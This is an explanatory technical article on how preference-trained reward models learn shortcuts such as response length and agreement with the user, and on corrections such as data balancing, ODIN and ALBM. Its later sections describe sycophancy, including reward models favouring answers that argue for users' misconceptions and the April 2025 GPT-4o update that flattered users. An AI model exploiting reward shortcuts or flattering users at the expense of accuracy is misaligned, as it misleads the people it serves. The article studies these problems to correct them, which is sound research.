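# Shortcuts in reward models trained on preferences, and how to correct them

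## How comparisons train a reward model and how a shortcut gets in

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, the reward, that estimates how good a person would find the answer. Developers of chat assistants use reward models because nobody can write a formula for a helpful answer, but almost anyone can pick the better of two answers. The reward model learns from a large number of these picks, and the developers then use its scores to train or steer a language model. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

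Annotators' picks also correlate with features that the developers didn't intend the reward model to learn. If annotators care about accuracy, and the more accurate of two answers also tends to be longer, the model can predict their picks fairly well by measuring length and ignoring accuracy. Few of the training comparisons will contradict this. Researchers call a feature used this way, such as length, a shortcut or a spurious feature. Agreement with the user is another well-known example.

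### From preference pairs to a score

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. Developers first fine-tune a pretrained language model on good example answers. They then give this model a prompt, draw two answers from it and ask an annotator which is better. The prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer make up a preference pair. The reward model often starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with an extra layer on top that outputs a single number.

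To get from picks to numbers one needs an assumption about how scores relate to choices. The standard assumption comes from a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry on ranking by paired comparison. Write $r(x,y)$ for the reward of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, with $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The Bradley-Terry model then puts the probability of the annotator's choice at

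$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_w)}}{e^{r(x,y_w)}+e^{r(x,y_l)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The difference $r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)$ is the margin. Margins of 0, 1 and 3 correspond to a 50, 73 and 95 percent chance that the annotator picks $y_w$. Training adjusts the network to minimise the Bradley-Terry loss, which is the average of $-\log\sigma(\text{margin})$ over all preference pairs.

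This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a given prompt doesn't change it. The loss never reaches zero, and widening a positive margin always lowers it further, though by less as the margin grows. So any feature that widens margins on more pairs than it narrows them helps lower the loss, whether or not the annotators had that feature in mind.

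Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) show in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, minimising the loss with unlimited data and a flexible enough network recovers the reward behind those choices. But if the annotators themselves lean towards long or flattering answers (label bias), the recovered reward will also be higher for those answers, and more data of the same kind will not correct this.

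Annotators also disagree with one another, and *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the accuracy ceiling on some widely used human preference test sets at 60 to 70 percent for this reason. On such a test, a rule based only on length that matched 70 percent of the labels would be hard to tell from a good reward model.

### How developers use the reward

The language model that developers train or select for high reward is the policy. In reinforcement learning the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the score. Developers almost always add a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the fine-tuned model from the first stage. The objective is

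$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\,[r(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's distribution over answers has moved from the reference policy's, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on answers like those it has seen, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

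This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

with $Z(x)$ a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. In words, the best policy takes each answer the reference policy might write and multiplies its probability by the exponential of its reward over $\beta$. It follows that the odds of one answer against another change by a factor of $\exp(\text{reward gap}/\beta)$. Practical training algorithms only approximate this solution, but it is the point they aim for.

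Best-of-N doesn't train the policy. It draws N answers from the reference policy, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest reward. A larger N makes the selection stronger, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL divergence from the reference policy is at most $\log N-(N-1)/N$, which earlier papers had treated as the exact value. For N = 8, the bound is about 1.2.

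Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method Rafailov and colleagues introduced, skips the separate reward model. They solve the equation for $\pi^*$ backwards, which expresses the reward in terms of the policy. Write $\rho(y)=\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ for the factor by which training has changed the probability of answer $y$. At the exact solution, where $\pi=\pi^*$, the reward is

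$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\rho(y)+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels from every margin. The margin is then $\beta$ times the logarithm of $\rho(y_w)/\rho(y_l)$, and one can put it into the Bradley-Terry loss and train the policy on the preference pairs directly:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)}\right)\right].$$

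The policy now also serves as an implicit reward model. This does little to prevent shortcuts, because the policy is trained with the same loss on the same pairs and so directly learns the same features that happen to accompany preferred responses.

### What makes a feature a shortcut

The idea of a shortcut is older than reward models. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gave it its general form by defining a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on standard benchmarks but fails under harder or merely different conditions. The paper draws mostly on image classifiers, and its best-known example is a network that recognises cows on grassland but not on a beach, because it relied largely on the grass.

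Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, carry this over to preference data; their own method, PRISM, adds shortcut penalties to the Bradley-Terry loss. They picture an encoder that sorts everything about a prompt and its answer into two separate parts. One part, $z_g$, holds the features people want, such as accuracy. The other, $z_s$, holds spurious features such as verbosity, tone and sycophancy. The true reward depends on $z_g$ alone. In the training pairs, however, $z_s$ tends to go along with the chosen label, and a network that minimises the loss can use it. Now test the same network on pairs where $z_g$ keeps its old distribution but $z_s$ no longer tracks the label. If the network had been relying on $z_s$, its accuracy drops sharply:

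$$P_{\text{new}}\big[r(x,y_w)>r(x,y_l)\big]\;\ll\;P_{\text{train}}\big[r(x,y_w)>r(x,y_l)\big].$$

This definition lets one look for the drop without examining the network's internals. But the split behind it is idealised. Nobody observes $z_g$ directly, and Ye and colleagues assume that the two parts do not overlap, whereas an answer may be long because it contains more of what the user asked for. The preference pairs cannot identify the two parts either. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reward Bias Substitution* that many different reward functions fit the same pairs equally well, however many pairs one collects, so a spurious feature can look just like a relevant one. Their formal test of whether a feature is spurious therefore refers to the true reward, which the pairs do not reveal.

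*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example of a shortcut, in which one reward model scored three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered its score by only 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raised its score by 0.19, to 4.66. The example covers only one prompt and one reward model.

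### A worked example: 70 pairs out of 100

Take 100 preference pairs, each with one long and one short answer, and suppose annotators chose the long answer in 70 of them. Suppose also that length is the only feature the reward model can use. It then has a single number to fit, the gap $d$ between the score of a long answer and the score of a short one. The average loss is

$$-0.7\log\sigma(d)-0.3\log\sigma(-d),$$

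which is lowest where $\sigma(d)=0.7$, that is, at $d=\ln(0.7/0.3)\approx 0.85$. So far nothing has gone wrong. The gap is modest, and it reports the annotators' choices faithfully.

Optimising a policy against this reward with $\beta=0.1$ multiplies the odds of a long answer over a short one by $\exp(0.85/0.1)$, or more exactly $(7/3)^{10}$, which is about 4,800. If the reference policy writes long and short answers equally often, the optimised policy writes roughly one short answer in 4,800. Even if the reference policy writes long answers only 1 percent of the time, the optimised policy writes them 98 percent of the time.

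The KL penalty is meant to prevent this, but it is too small here. Going from half long answers to only long answers raises the expected reward by about 0.42. The KL divergence of that move is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, so at $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is only 0.07. Xiao and colleagues report the same pattern from their own analysis, in which a preference above 70 percent in the reward model becomes a probability above 99 percent in the policy at $\beta=0.1$. They find that the policy reproduces the annotators' 70 percent when $\beta=1$ and the reference policy favours neither answer, and they note that no real language model meets the second condition.

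The table works the example through for weaker preferences too, assuming a reference policy that writes long and short answers equally often.

| Annotators choose the longer answer | Fitted reward gap | Long answers at the optimum, β = 1 | Long answers at the optimum, β = 0.1 | Long answers under best-of-8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 60% | 0.41 | 60% | 98.3% | 99.6% |
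| 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 99.98% | 99.6% |

The last column stays the same because best-of-N uses only the ranking of the answers, not the size of the gap between them. A short answer is chosen only if all eight draws are short, which happens one time in 256. So a preference that barely differs from a coin toss has the same effect as a strong one, at least when the reward model measures only length.

The value $\beta=0.1$ is not extreme. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, human ratings were best with a KL coefficient of about 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. The comparison is loose, because a coefficient's effect depends on the scale of the rewards. The factor of 4,800 comes from the exact solution of the equation, and a real training run may stop well before reaching it. Real reward models also respond to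 many features at once, so a long answer with a glaring error may still score below a shorter one.

The direction of the effect does not depend on these simplifications in the same way. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive it for any feature and any reward. Let $g$ equal 1 when an answer has the feature and 0 when it does not. In the notation used here (they define $\beta$ the other way up), the change in how often the feature appears is

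$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[g]=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\big(g,\;e^{r/\beta}\big).$$

The feature becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the exponentiated reward among the reference policy's answers. Best-of-N follows a similar formula, with the answer's reward percentile raised to the power N − 1 in place of the exponential. Both weights grow steeply, so under strong optimisation a few very high-scoring answers can determine whether the feature becomes more common, even if the average correlation points the other way. An average correlation between reward and length is therefore a reliable guide only when optimisation is weak.

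The formula applies equally to shortcuts and wanted qualities, so optimisation also amplifies accuracy wherever accuracy raises the reward. How much each quality grows plausibly depends on how easily the policy can increase it. A policy can lengthen almost any answer, but training on a reward cannot readily supply a fact that the network lacks.

### The benchmarks

RewardBench and RM-Bench test the reward model itself, on fixed sets of answers. RewardBench pairs a verified better answer with a worse one in four sections (Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning). Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the better answer scores higher, so guessing yields 50 percent. Lambert and colleagues' original overall score also includes a fifth section of older test sets at half weight, while Ye and colleagues describe theirs as the average of the four. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025)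 is a harder successor, on which reward models score about 20 points lower on average.

RM-Bench has about 1,300 prompts, each with a right and a wrong answer. Every answer appears in three styles: concise, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting. In Normal pairs, both answers have the same style. In Easy pairs, the right answer has the more elaborate style, and in Hard pairs, the wrong answer does. A preference for elaborate style therefore raises a reward model's accuracy on Easy pairs and lowers it on Hard pairs.

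The best model overall in Liu and colleagues' 2024 tests, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0 percent on Easy pairs, 74.7 on Normal and 46.6 on Hard. This drop fits Ye and colleagues' definition, and the Hard score is below chance. A high Hard score doesn't rule out a shortcut, however, so it has to be read alongside the Easy score. Another model in the same tests, SOLAR-10.7B, scored 69.4 on Hard but only 57.5 on Easy, which suggests a bias towards plain, short answers.

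This kind of accuracy also depends only on which answer scores higher, while the policy is affected by how much higher it scores. Lamparth and colleagues note that multiplying every reward by a constant has the same effect on the policy as dividing $\beta$ by that constant, so two reward models with identical rankings, and therefore identical benchmark scores, can produce quite different policies.

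AlpacaEval 2 tests the policy instead. GPT-4 Turbo acts as the judge, comparing the policy's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average probability the judge gives to the policy's answer being better. Because the judge favours longer answers, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) fits a logistic regression that predicts its verdicts from the identity of the model, the difference in length and the difficulty of the instruction. Setting the length term to zero then gives a length-controlled win rate. Prompting the baseline model to be verbose rather than concise raised its raw win rate against its own standard answers from 22.9 to 64.3 percent, but its length-controlled win rate only from 41.9 to 51.6 percent.

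## Response length: a feature that is partly a shortcut

Researchers have studied length more than any other shortcut, partly because it is easy to measure by counting tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes). It is harder to tell how much of a preference for length is a mistake. A long answer may be padded or may contain the explanation the user needed, and a reward model that tracks length scores both higher.

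### How much of the gain came from longer answers

By 2023 several groups had noticed that RLHF makes answers longer, and most had attributed this to the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF depended on length. They trained reward models and policies, all based on the 7-billion-parameter Llama model, on three sets of preference pairs. WebGPT has long answers to general questions, compared by human annotators. Stack has technical answers from the Stack Exchange sites, ranked by users' upvotes. RLCD has conversations for which a language model wrote a good answer and then a bad one under a prompt asking for unhelpful output. Reinforcement learning lengthened the average answer from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

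To see how much of the gain in reward came from length, Singhal and colleagues sorted the answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide. Answers in one bucket have nearly the same length, so length can't explain a rise in average reward within it. They then averaged these rises, giving more weight to fuller buckets, and divided the result by the total gain in reward. The share of the gain not explained by length was 2 percent on WebGPT, 27 percent on RLCD and 53 percent on Stack. The Stack figure may be higher because the starting model's answers there were already close to the length limit.

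The 2 percent is based on few buckets, because the WebGPT policy had lengthened its answers so much that few buckets held answers from both before and after training. With a KL penalty three times as strong, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15 percent. The method also attributes to length any improvement that comes with it, such as when a longer answer scores higher because it covers a point that the short one left out. So 98 percent is an upper bound on what length alone explains.

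A second experiment replaced the reward model with a reward that depended only on length. The reward for an answer of $\ell$ tokens was $1-|\ell/L-1|$, where $L$ was a target length (156 tokens on WebGPT). A panel of simulated annotators compared the resulting policy with the starting model and preferred the length-only policy in 56 percent of comparisons on WebGPT, 59 percent on Stack and 64 percent on RLCD. The policy trained on the learned reward beat the starting model in 58, 58 and 63 percent of comparisons, respectively.

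The simulated annotators' own preference for long answers can't fully explain the win rates of the policy trained for length alone. When Singhal and colleagues drew eight answers from the starting model and kept the longest, these won only 48 percent of comparisons on WebGPT, although they were longer than the trained policy's answers. They guess that the KL penalty made the difference. Repetition is the easiest way to lengthen an answer, but it takes the policy far from the reference model, so a policy that has to stay close must add content instead. Without the penalty, the trained policy's win rate on RLCD fell from 64 to 51 percent. If they are right, rewarding length alone also led the policy to add some content.

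### What balancing the data cost

The obvious remedy is to balance the data so that length no longer predicts which answer was chosen. Singhal and colleagues grouped the pairs by difference in length, in steps of 10 tokens, and discarded surplus pairs until the chosen answer was, for example, 20 tokens longer exactly as often as it was 20 tokens shorter. They then trained a new reward model on the remaining pairs. The correlations in the table are averages over sets of eight answers to the same prompt.

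| Dataset | Accuracy of always choosing the longer answer | Reward model's accuracy, before and after balancing | Correlation of reward with length, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 61.5% → 52.6% | 0.72 → −0.13 |
| Stack | 59.6% | 70% → 61.9% | 0.55 → −0.09 |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 80% → 73.1% | 0.67 → 0.62 |

On WebGPT, balancing removed the correlation, but it also removed most of the model's accuracy above chance. The balanced model did worse than the rule of always choosing the longer answer. Some loss was expected, because the test pairs still favoured long answers and a model that ignores length can't benefit from that. But balancing lowered accuracy by 8.9 points, whereas length alone gave only a 5.7-point gain over chance. Most of the data also remained after balancing, since the imbalance on WebGPT implies a cut of somewhat more than 11 percent of the pairs. It seems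 likely that the model also lost some useful signal that came with length.

On RLCD the correlation hardly changed. Singhal and colleagues examined the training runs to find out why, and found that most pairs never acquired a clear margin in either direction. Most pairs with a clear margin followed the rule that longer is better, as did the model's most confident mistakes. A small set of easy pairs may therefore teach the rule even when the data as a whole favor neither longer nor shorter responses.

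Lower reward model accuracy did not always mean a worse policy. On Stack, the policy trained on the balanced reward model wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and still won 57 percent of comparisons with the standard policy. On RLCD, the policy trained the same way won only 44 percent. A lower correlation with length does not always reduce accuracy either. Adding pairs in which an answer to the prompt beats an answer to a different prompt lowered the correlation on WebGPT to 0.35 and raised accuracy by a point.

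### ODIN: learning a length reward in order to discard it

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *ODIN*, left the data alone and changed the reward model. Instead of a single output layer, or head, ODIN has two on the same internal representation of an answer, one for a quality reward $r_Q$ and one for a length reward $r_L$. During training their sum goes into the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_Q(x,y_w)+r_L(x,y_w)-r_Q(x,y_l)-r_L(x,y_l)\big).$$

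The two heads only have to explain the annotators' choices jointly, so the length head can account for whatever length explains. A second term assigns the roles. With $\ell$ for the number of tokens and $\rho$ for the Pearson correlation over a training batch, it is

$$|\rho(r_Q,\ell)|-\rho(r_L,\ell).$$

This is lowest, at −1, when the length head's score correlates perfectly with length and the quality head's score has no linear correlation with length. A third term, $|W_QW_L^{\top}|$, pushes the weight vectors of the two heads towards a right angle, so that they use different directions in the representation. A quality head with all its weights at zero would satisfy both extra terms, so the method also normalises the weights. After reward training, the developers discard the length head and optimise the policy against $r_Q$ alone.

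Chen and colleagues tested this on human-ranked conversations from the OpenAssistant project, with the open chat model Vicuna-7B as the base. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1 to 69.2 percent. This method seems to lose far less accuracy than balancing does.

But ODIN still favored longer answers. Annotators chose the longer answer in 66 percent of the test pairs. ODIN ranked 82.4 percent of those pairs correctly, but only 45.4 percent of the pairs in which annotators chose the shorter answer. Overall, it scored the longer answer higher in about 73 percent of pairs, compared with about 78 percent for the plain reward model. ODIN therefore removed less than half of the plain model's excess preference for longer answers, relative to the annotators. The likely reason is that the correlation pools answers to many different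 prompts, whereas accuracy compares two answers to the same prompt. A model can therefore prefer the longer of two answers even when the pooled correlation is zero.

Chen and colleagues compared policies at equal average length with GPT-4 as the judge, which removes most of the effect of its length bias. From about 210 tokens upwards, GPT-4 rated the best ODIN policies above the best policies trained on the plain reward model, under two reinforcement learning algorithms. Eight students who rated answers to 60 prompts in each comparison also preferred the ODIN policies. Subtracting a fixed penalty per token during reinforcement learning also improved the policies, but by less.

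Other groups have had less success with ODIN. *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025) rebuilt it on the same Vicuna-7B but trained it on WebGPT, where it was 57.9 percent accurate, against 62.2 percent for the plain model. *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2026) rebuilt it on the smaller OpenLLaMA-3B. The resulting policy wrote answers half as long as the starting model's, and its length-controlled win rate was 12.2 percent, below the starting model's 17.0 percent. The rebuilt reward model scored 49.6 percent on RewardBench, no better than guessing, but this doesn't explain the bad policy, because the paper's own reward model, trained on counterfactual pairs, scored 50.6 percent and produced a policy with a win rate of 37.2 percent.

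Both groups tested ODIN as a rival to their own method, so their poor results are weak evidence against it. Bu and colleagues used a single learning rate for all their reward models, whereas Chen and colleagues had picked the best of three. The ODIN that Bu and colleagues trained was roughly neutral about length, scoring the longer answer higher in only about 48 percent of pairs, and it lost four points of accuracy where the original lost one. The datasets differ, so the comparison is loose, but the original ODIN may have stayed accurate partly because it kept much of its preference for length.

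### ALBM: a weight that depends on the prompt

Bu and colleagues blame the lost accuracy on treating every prompt alike. In one of their two examples, a request that begins "Explain to me like I'm five" needs a long answer to cover every step that a better-informed reader could fill in. In the other, the user asks "What gives non-pepper things like garlic their spice?" and wants a short answer with a single fact and perhaps a sentence on how it works.

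Their method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), keeps ODIN's two heads and adds a third that reads only the prompt and returns a weight $w(x)$. The reward is

$$r(x,y)=r_Q(x,y)+w(x)\,r_L(x,y).$$

$w(x)$ should be near zero for the garlic question and large for the request for an explanation. The model learns this weight from the preference pairs, through a Bradley-Terry loss on the combined reward, so nobody labels the prompts. The method keeps ODIN's correlation and right-angle terms, and gives each of the two reward heads its own Bradley-Terry loss, so that each must predict the annotators' choices by itself. After training, the developers use all three heads. A forward pass takes 0.75 percent longer than with a standard reward model.

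The table gives the results on WebGPT. GPT-4o judged the policies, and ties make up the rest of the last column.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Errors when annotators chose the longer answer | Errors when they chose the shorter | Longer answer scores higher | Average length of the policy's answers | Policy wins / losses against the plain policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% | about 74% | 261 | – |
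| Balanced data | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% | about 48% | 125 | 25% / 45% |
| ODIN, rebuilt | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% | about 48% | 206 | 28% / 31% |
| ALBM | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% | about 60% | 228 | 37% / 28% |

The fifth column can be calculated from the third and fourth if annotators chose the longer answer in about 59 percent of the test pairs, as the plain model's figures imply. By this measure, ALBM favours the longer answer about as often as the annotators did, the plain model much more often, and the two neutral models less often. ALBM also has the lowest pooled correlation of the four models, at −0.02, which is another reason not to judge a correction by pooled correlation.

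Its policy wrote shorter answers than the plain policy and won more often, so a judge's bias toward longer answers can't explain the result. That bias could explain the plain policy's narrow win over ODIN, whose answers were a fifth shorter.

Bu and colleagues call the pairs in which the longer answer won "length-sensitive" and the rest "length-neutral". These labels depend only on which answer the annotator chose, so the garlic question counts as length-sensitive whenever someone picked the longer reply, even if length had nothing to do with the choice. Better evidence that $w(x)$ responds to the prompt comes from a test on Reddit questions about academia, cooking, baking and the law. Bu and colleagues lengthened the chosen answers and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse, and measured how much accuracy changed. ALBM's accuracy tended to change more on forums where length was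 more strongly linked to human ratings, while ODIN's changed little on any of them.

ALBM is not reliably more accurate than a plain reward model. With Llama-3-8B as the base, its accuracy was 63.3 percent, compared with 64.5 percent for the plain model, and on the Stack data it was 59.1 percent, compared with 60.7 percent. ALBM did beat both neutral models in every setting tested.

### When a longer answer deserves to win

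All these accuracies treat the annotators' choices as correct, including any that reflect a bias towards long answers, so we need to know what people gain from the extra words.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, divide an answer's appeal into two parts:

$$Q(y\mid x)\;\propto\;D(y\mid x)+H(y\mid x).$$

Desirability, $D$, is the probability that an annotator would accept the answer. It covers correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and does not depend on length. Information mass, $H$, is the amount of information in the answer, estimated by its conditional entropy given the instruction, and tends to grow with length. The equation is an assumption, and it adds a probability to an entropy without setting their relative weights, so it is more useful for sorting cases than for predicting scores.

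Separating added information from added length works, at least with GPT-4 as the judge and GPT-4's standard answers as the opponent. Pasting the same answer three times triples its length without adding information, and the win rate fell below 50 percent. Long answers full of unrelated detail also lost. Answers written to be detailed beat the standard ones, which beat concise ones. When Hu and colleagues asked for answers in set length ranges, the win rate rose from 21 percent at an average of 146 words to 71 percent at 708, then fell to 67 percent at 913, although the measured information still rose slightly.

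Human judges also preferred the detailed answers. In comparisons by 25 people working in the technology industry, concise answers won 10.8 percent of the time against the standard answers and detailed ones won 61.6 percent. Detailed answers still won 56.0 percent of the time against answers of similar length, so about half of their lead did not depend on being longer. Hu and colleagues also scored the three kinds of answer with ten common reward models. All ten gave the detailed answers the highest average score and the concise ones the lowest, which Hu and colleagues take as a sign of length bias. But people ranked the three kinds in the same order, so the order alone doesn't show that the reward models are biased, though the size of the gaps might.

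The preference for length is plainly wrong on some prompts. In one of the paper's examples, the prompt asks whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 chose a rambling answer of several hundred words, while people chose the shorter one.

Removing the influence of length altogether makes other judgements worse. The concise answers had a length-controlled win rate of 35.2 percent, more than three times their win rate with human judges. GPT-4's uncorrected rate of 16.0 percent was much closer to the human rate. The detailed answers had a length-controlled win rate of 54.1 percent, compared with 61.6 percent from human judges.

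### How much credit length should get

A small calculation shows why the best amount of credit for length lies between full credit and none. Suppose that an answer's true quality is $D+I$, where $D$ is desirability and $I$ is useful information, and that its length is $I+P$, where $P$ is padding. Assume that $D$, $I$ and $P$ are independent and normally distributed with equal variance. A reward model that can detect desirability and length, but can't distinguish information from padding, scores answers by $D+w(I+P)$, where $w$ is the weight on length. At $w=1$ it misranks about one pair in five. At $w=0$, which is complete neutrality to length, it misranks one in four. The best weight is $w=\tfrac12$, at which it misranks one in six.

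In general the best weight is the share of the variation in length that comes from information:

$$w=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(I)}{\mathrm{Var}(I)+\mathrm{Var}(P)}.$$

This share depends on the prompt. Once an answer to the garlic question has named the compound, nearly everything further is padding, so $w$ should be close to zero. In an explanation for a beginner, much of the extra length is information. A reward model that could recognise padding directly would do even better, but it also would not be neutral to length, because true quality has a correlation of 0.5 with length when the variances are equal.

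Corrections that ignore this can easily go too far. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 works on correcting reward models and preference training, and count *A Long Way to Go* and the ALBM paper among the five in which quality fell in some setting. They also applied the method of *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024), which subtracts an estimated length effect from finished scores, to four strong recent reward models. All four ended up scoring longer answers to the same AlpacaEval prompt lower than shorter ones. When they ran their own training with a length penalty, the answers became shorter and less accurate. A reward model should therefore be completely neutral to length only on prompts where extra length is just padding.

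## Sycophancy: when the labels themselves reward agreement

A sycophantic answer agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. Like length, agreement can be a shortcut, but annotators may also choose an answer because it agrees with the user. In that case, the error is in the labels, and a reward model that favors agreement has learned them correctly.

This problem is a form of label bias, in which the labels differ systematically from what the designers want to predict. *From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example in which using healthcare spending as a proxy for medical need led to racial disparities in who received care.

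Label bias can affect length too, but it is more central to sycophancy. More data doesn't remove the bias, and a test on new pairs won't reveal it, because agreement predicts the new labels as well as it predicted the old ones. Agreement is also harder to measure than length because it depends on the prompt as well as the answer. Researchers have also found it harder to remove with a linear correction.

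### What annotators' choices reward

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for this bias in preference pairs that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had collected to train helpful assistants. They took 15,000 pairs and had GPT-4 compare the two answers on 23 features, such as which was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's views. They then fitted a logistic regression that predicts the annotator's choice from these comparisons:

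$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\phi_i\Big).$$

Here $\phi_i$ is 1 if answer $A$ has more of feature $i$, −1 if $B$ has more, and 0 if they are equal. This is a Bradley-Terry model whose reward is a weighted sum of human-readable features. It predicted 71.3 percent of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

Matching the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the best predictors of which answer was chosen, though an authoritative tone predicted more in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. No single feature changed that probability by more than about 6 percentage points.

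A six-point preference is small in a single comparison, but optimisation can amplify it. If a reward model learned exactly this preference, and a policy initially agreed with the user in half its answers, the exact solution at $\beta=0.1$ would raise that share to about 92 percent, other things being equal.

The feature is broader than sycophancy, however. GPT-4 was prompted to choose the answer that agreed better with "the preferences, biases, and beliefs explicitly stated by the human", and a similar question covered implied ones. An answer that offers a vegetarian recipe to a vegetarian does well on this question, even though that kind of agreement is desirable. The regression therefore shows that annotators reward answers that fit the user, but not how much of that fit is unwanted.

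### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues compared truthful answers with answers that agreed with a user's false belief. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty, based on the probability Claude 2 assigned to each being true. Each prompt had three kinds of answer: a bare correction, a helpful correction that explained the mistake, and a sycophantic answer that argued for the misconception.

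The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the sycophantic answer higher than the bare correction for 95 percent of the misconceptions. It usually scored the helpful correction higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic answer higher 45 percent of the time.

The 95 percent figure may partly reflect a preference for explanation or length, because the sycophantic answer made a case while the bare correction gave no details. Either preference would produce much the same result. The sycophantic answers were also unusually persuasive, since Sharma and colleagues had drawn 4,096 candidates for each and used a reward model to pick the best. The comparison with helpful corrections is fairer, but it still tests the reward model on these persuasive answers, which are harder to judge than typical ones.

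Five crowd-workers without internet access then compared each sycophantic answer with the helpful correction. They tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. These workers were not the users who held the false beliefs, so a wish to hear their own views confirmed can't fully explain their mistakes. Some probably shared the misconception or couldn't tell which argument was sound. Such errors bias the labels towards agreement even if no annotator likes flattery.

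Optimising against the Claude 2 reward model had mixed effects. Choosing the best of up to 32 answers made the starting model less likely to adopt a user's wrong answer or repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to judge a text more kindly when the user liked it.

Sharma and colleagues also tried starting the conversation with a short exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees. The same reward model then consistently selected less sycophantic answers, which suggests that it could often identify the more truthful answer but had learned to give agreement more credit in ordinary conversations. But it could not always do this. On the hardest misconceptions, with a policy instructed to be sycophantic, the answer that the ordinary reward model chose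 from 4,096 was still sycophantic about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for an ideal judge that always preferred the truth.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, to improve its default personality. Users soon noticed that the updated model praised almost anything they wrote. On 29 April, OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that it had withdrawn the update and restored an earlier version. The company explained that it uses signals such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and that this time it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

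*Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy*, a second statement in early May, gave more detail. The update had combined several changes, including a new reward signal built from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that together these changes had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Offline tests had looked good, and a small group of users seemed to like the new version in a live comparison. OpenAI launched the update even though some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None of the tests it used to decide on the launch measured sycophancy.

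OpenAI's account establishes that it added the new signal, that the updated model was too flattering and that it did not test for flattery before launch. Its explanation of the cause is a plausible guess, because several things changed at once and neither statement describes an experiment that added or removed the ratings signal alone.

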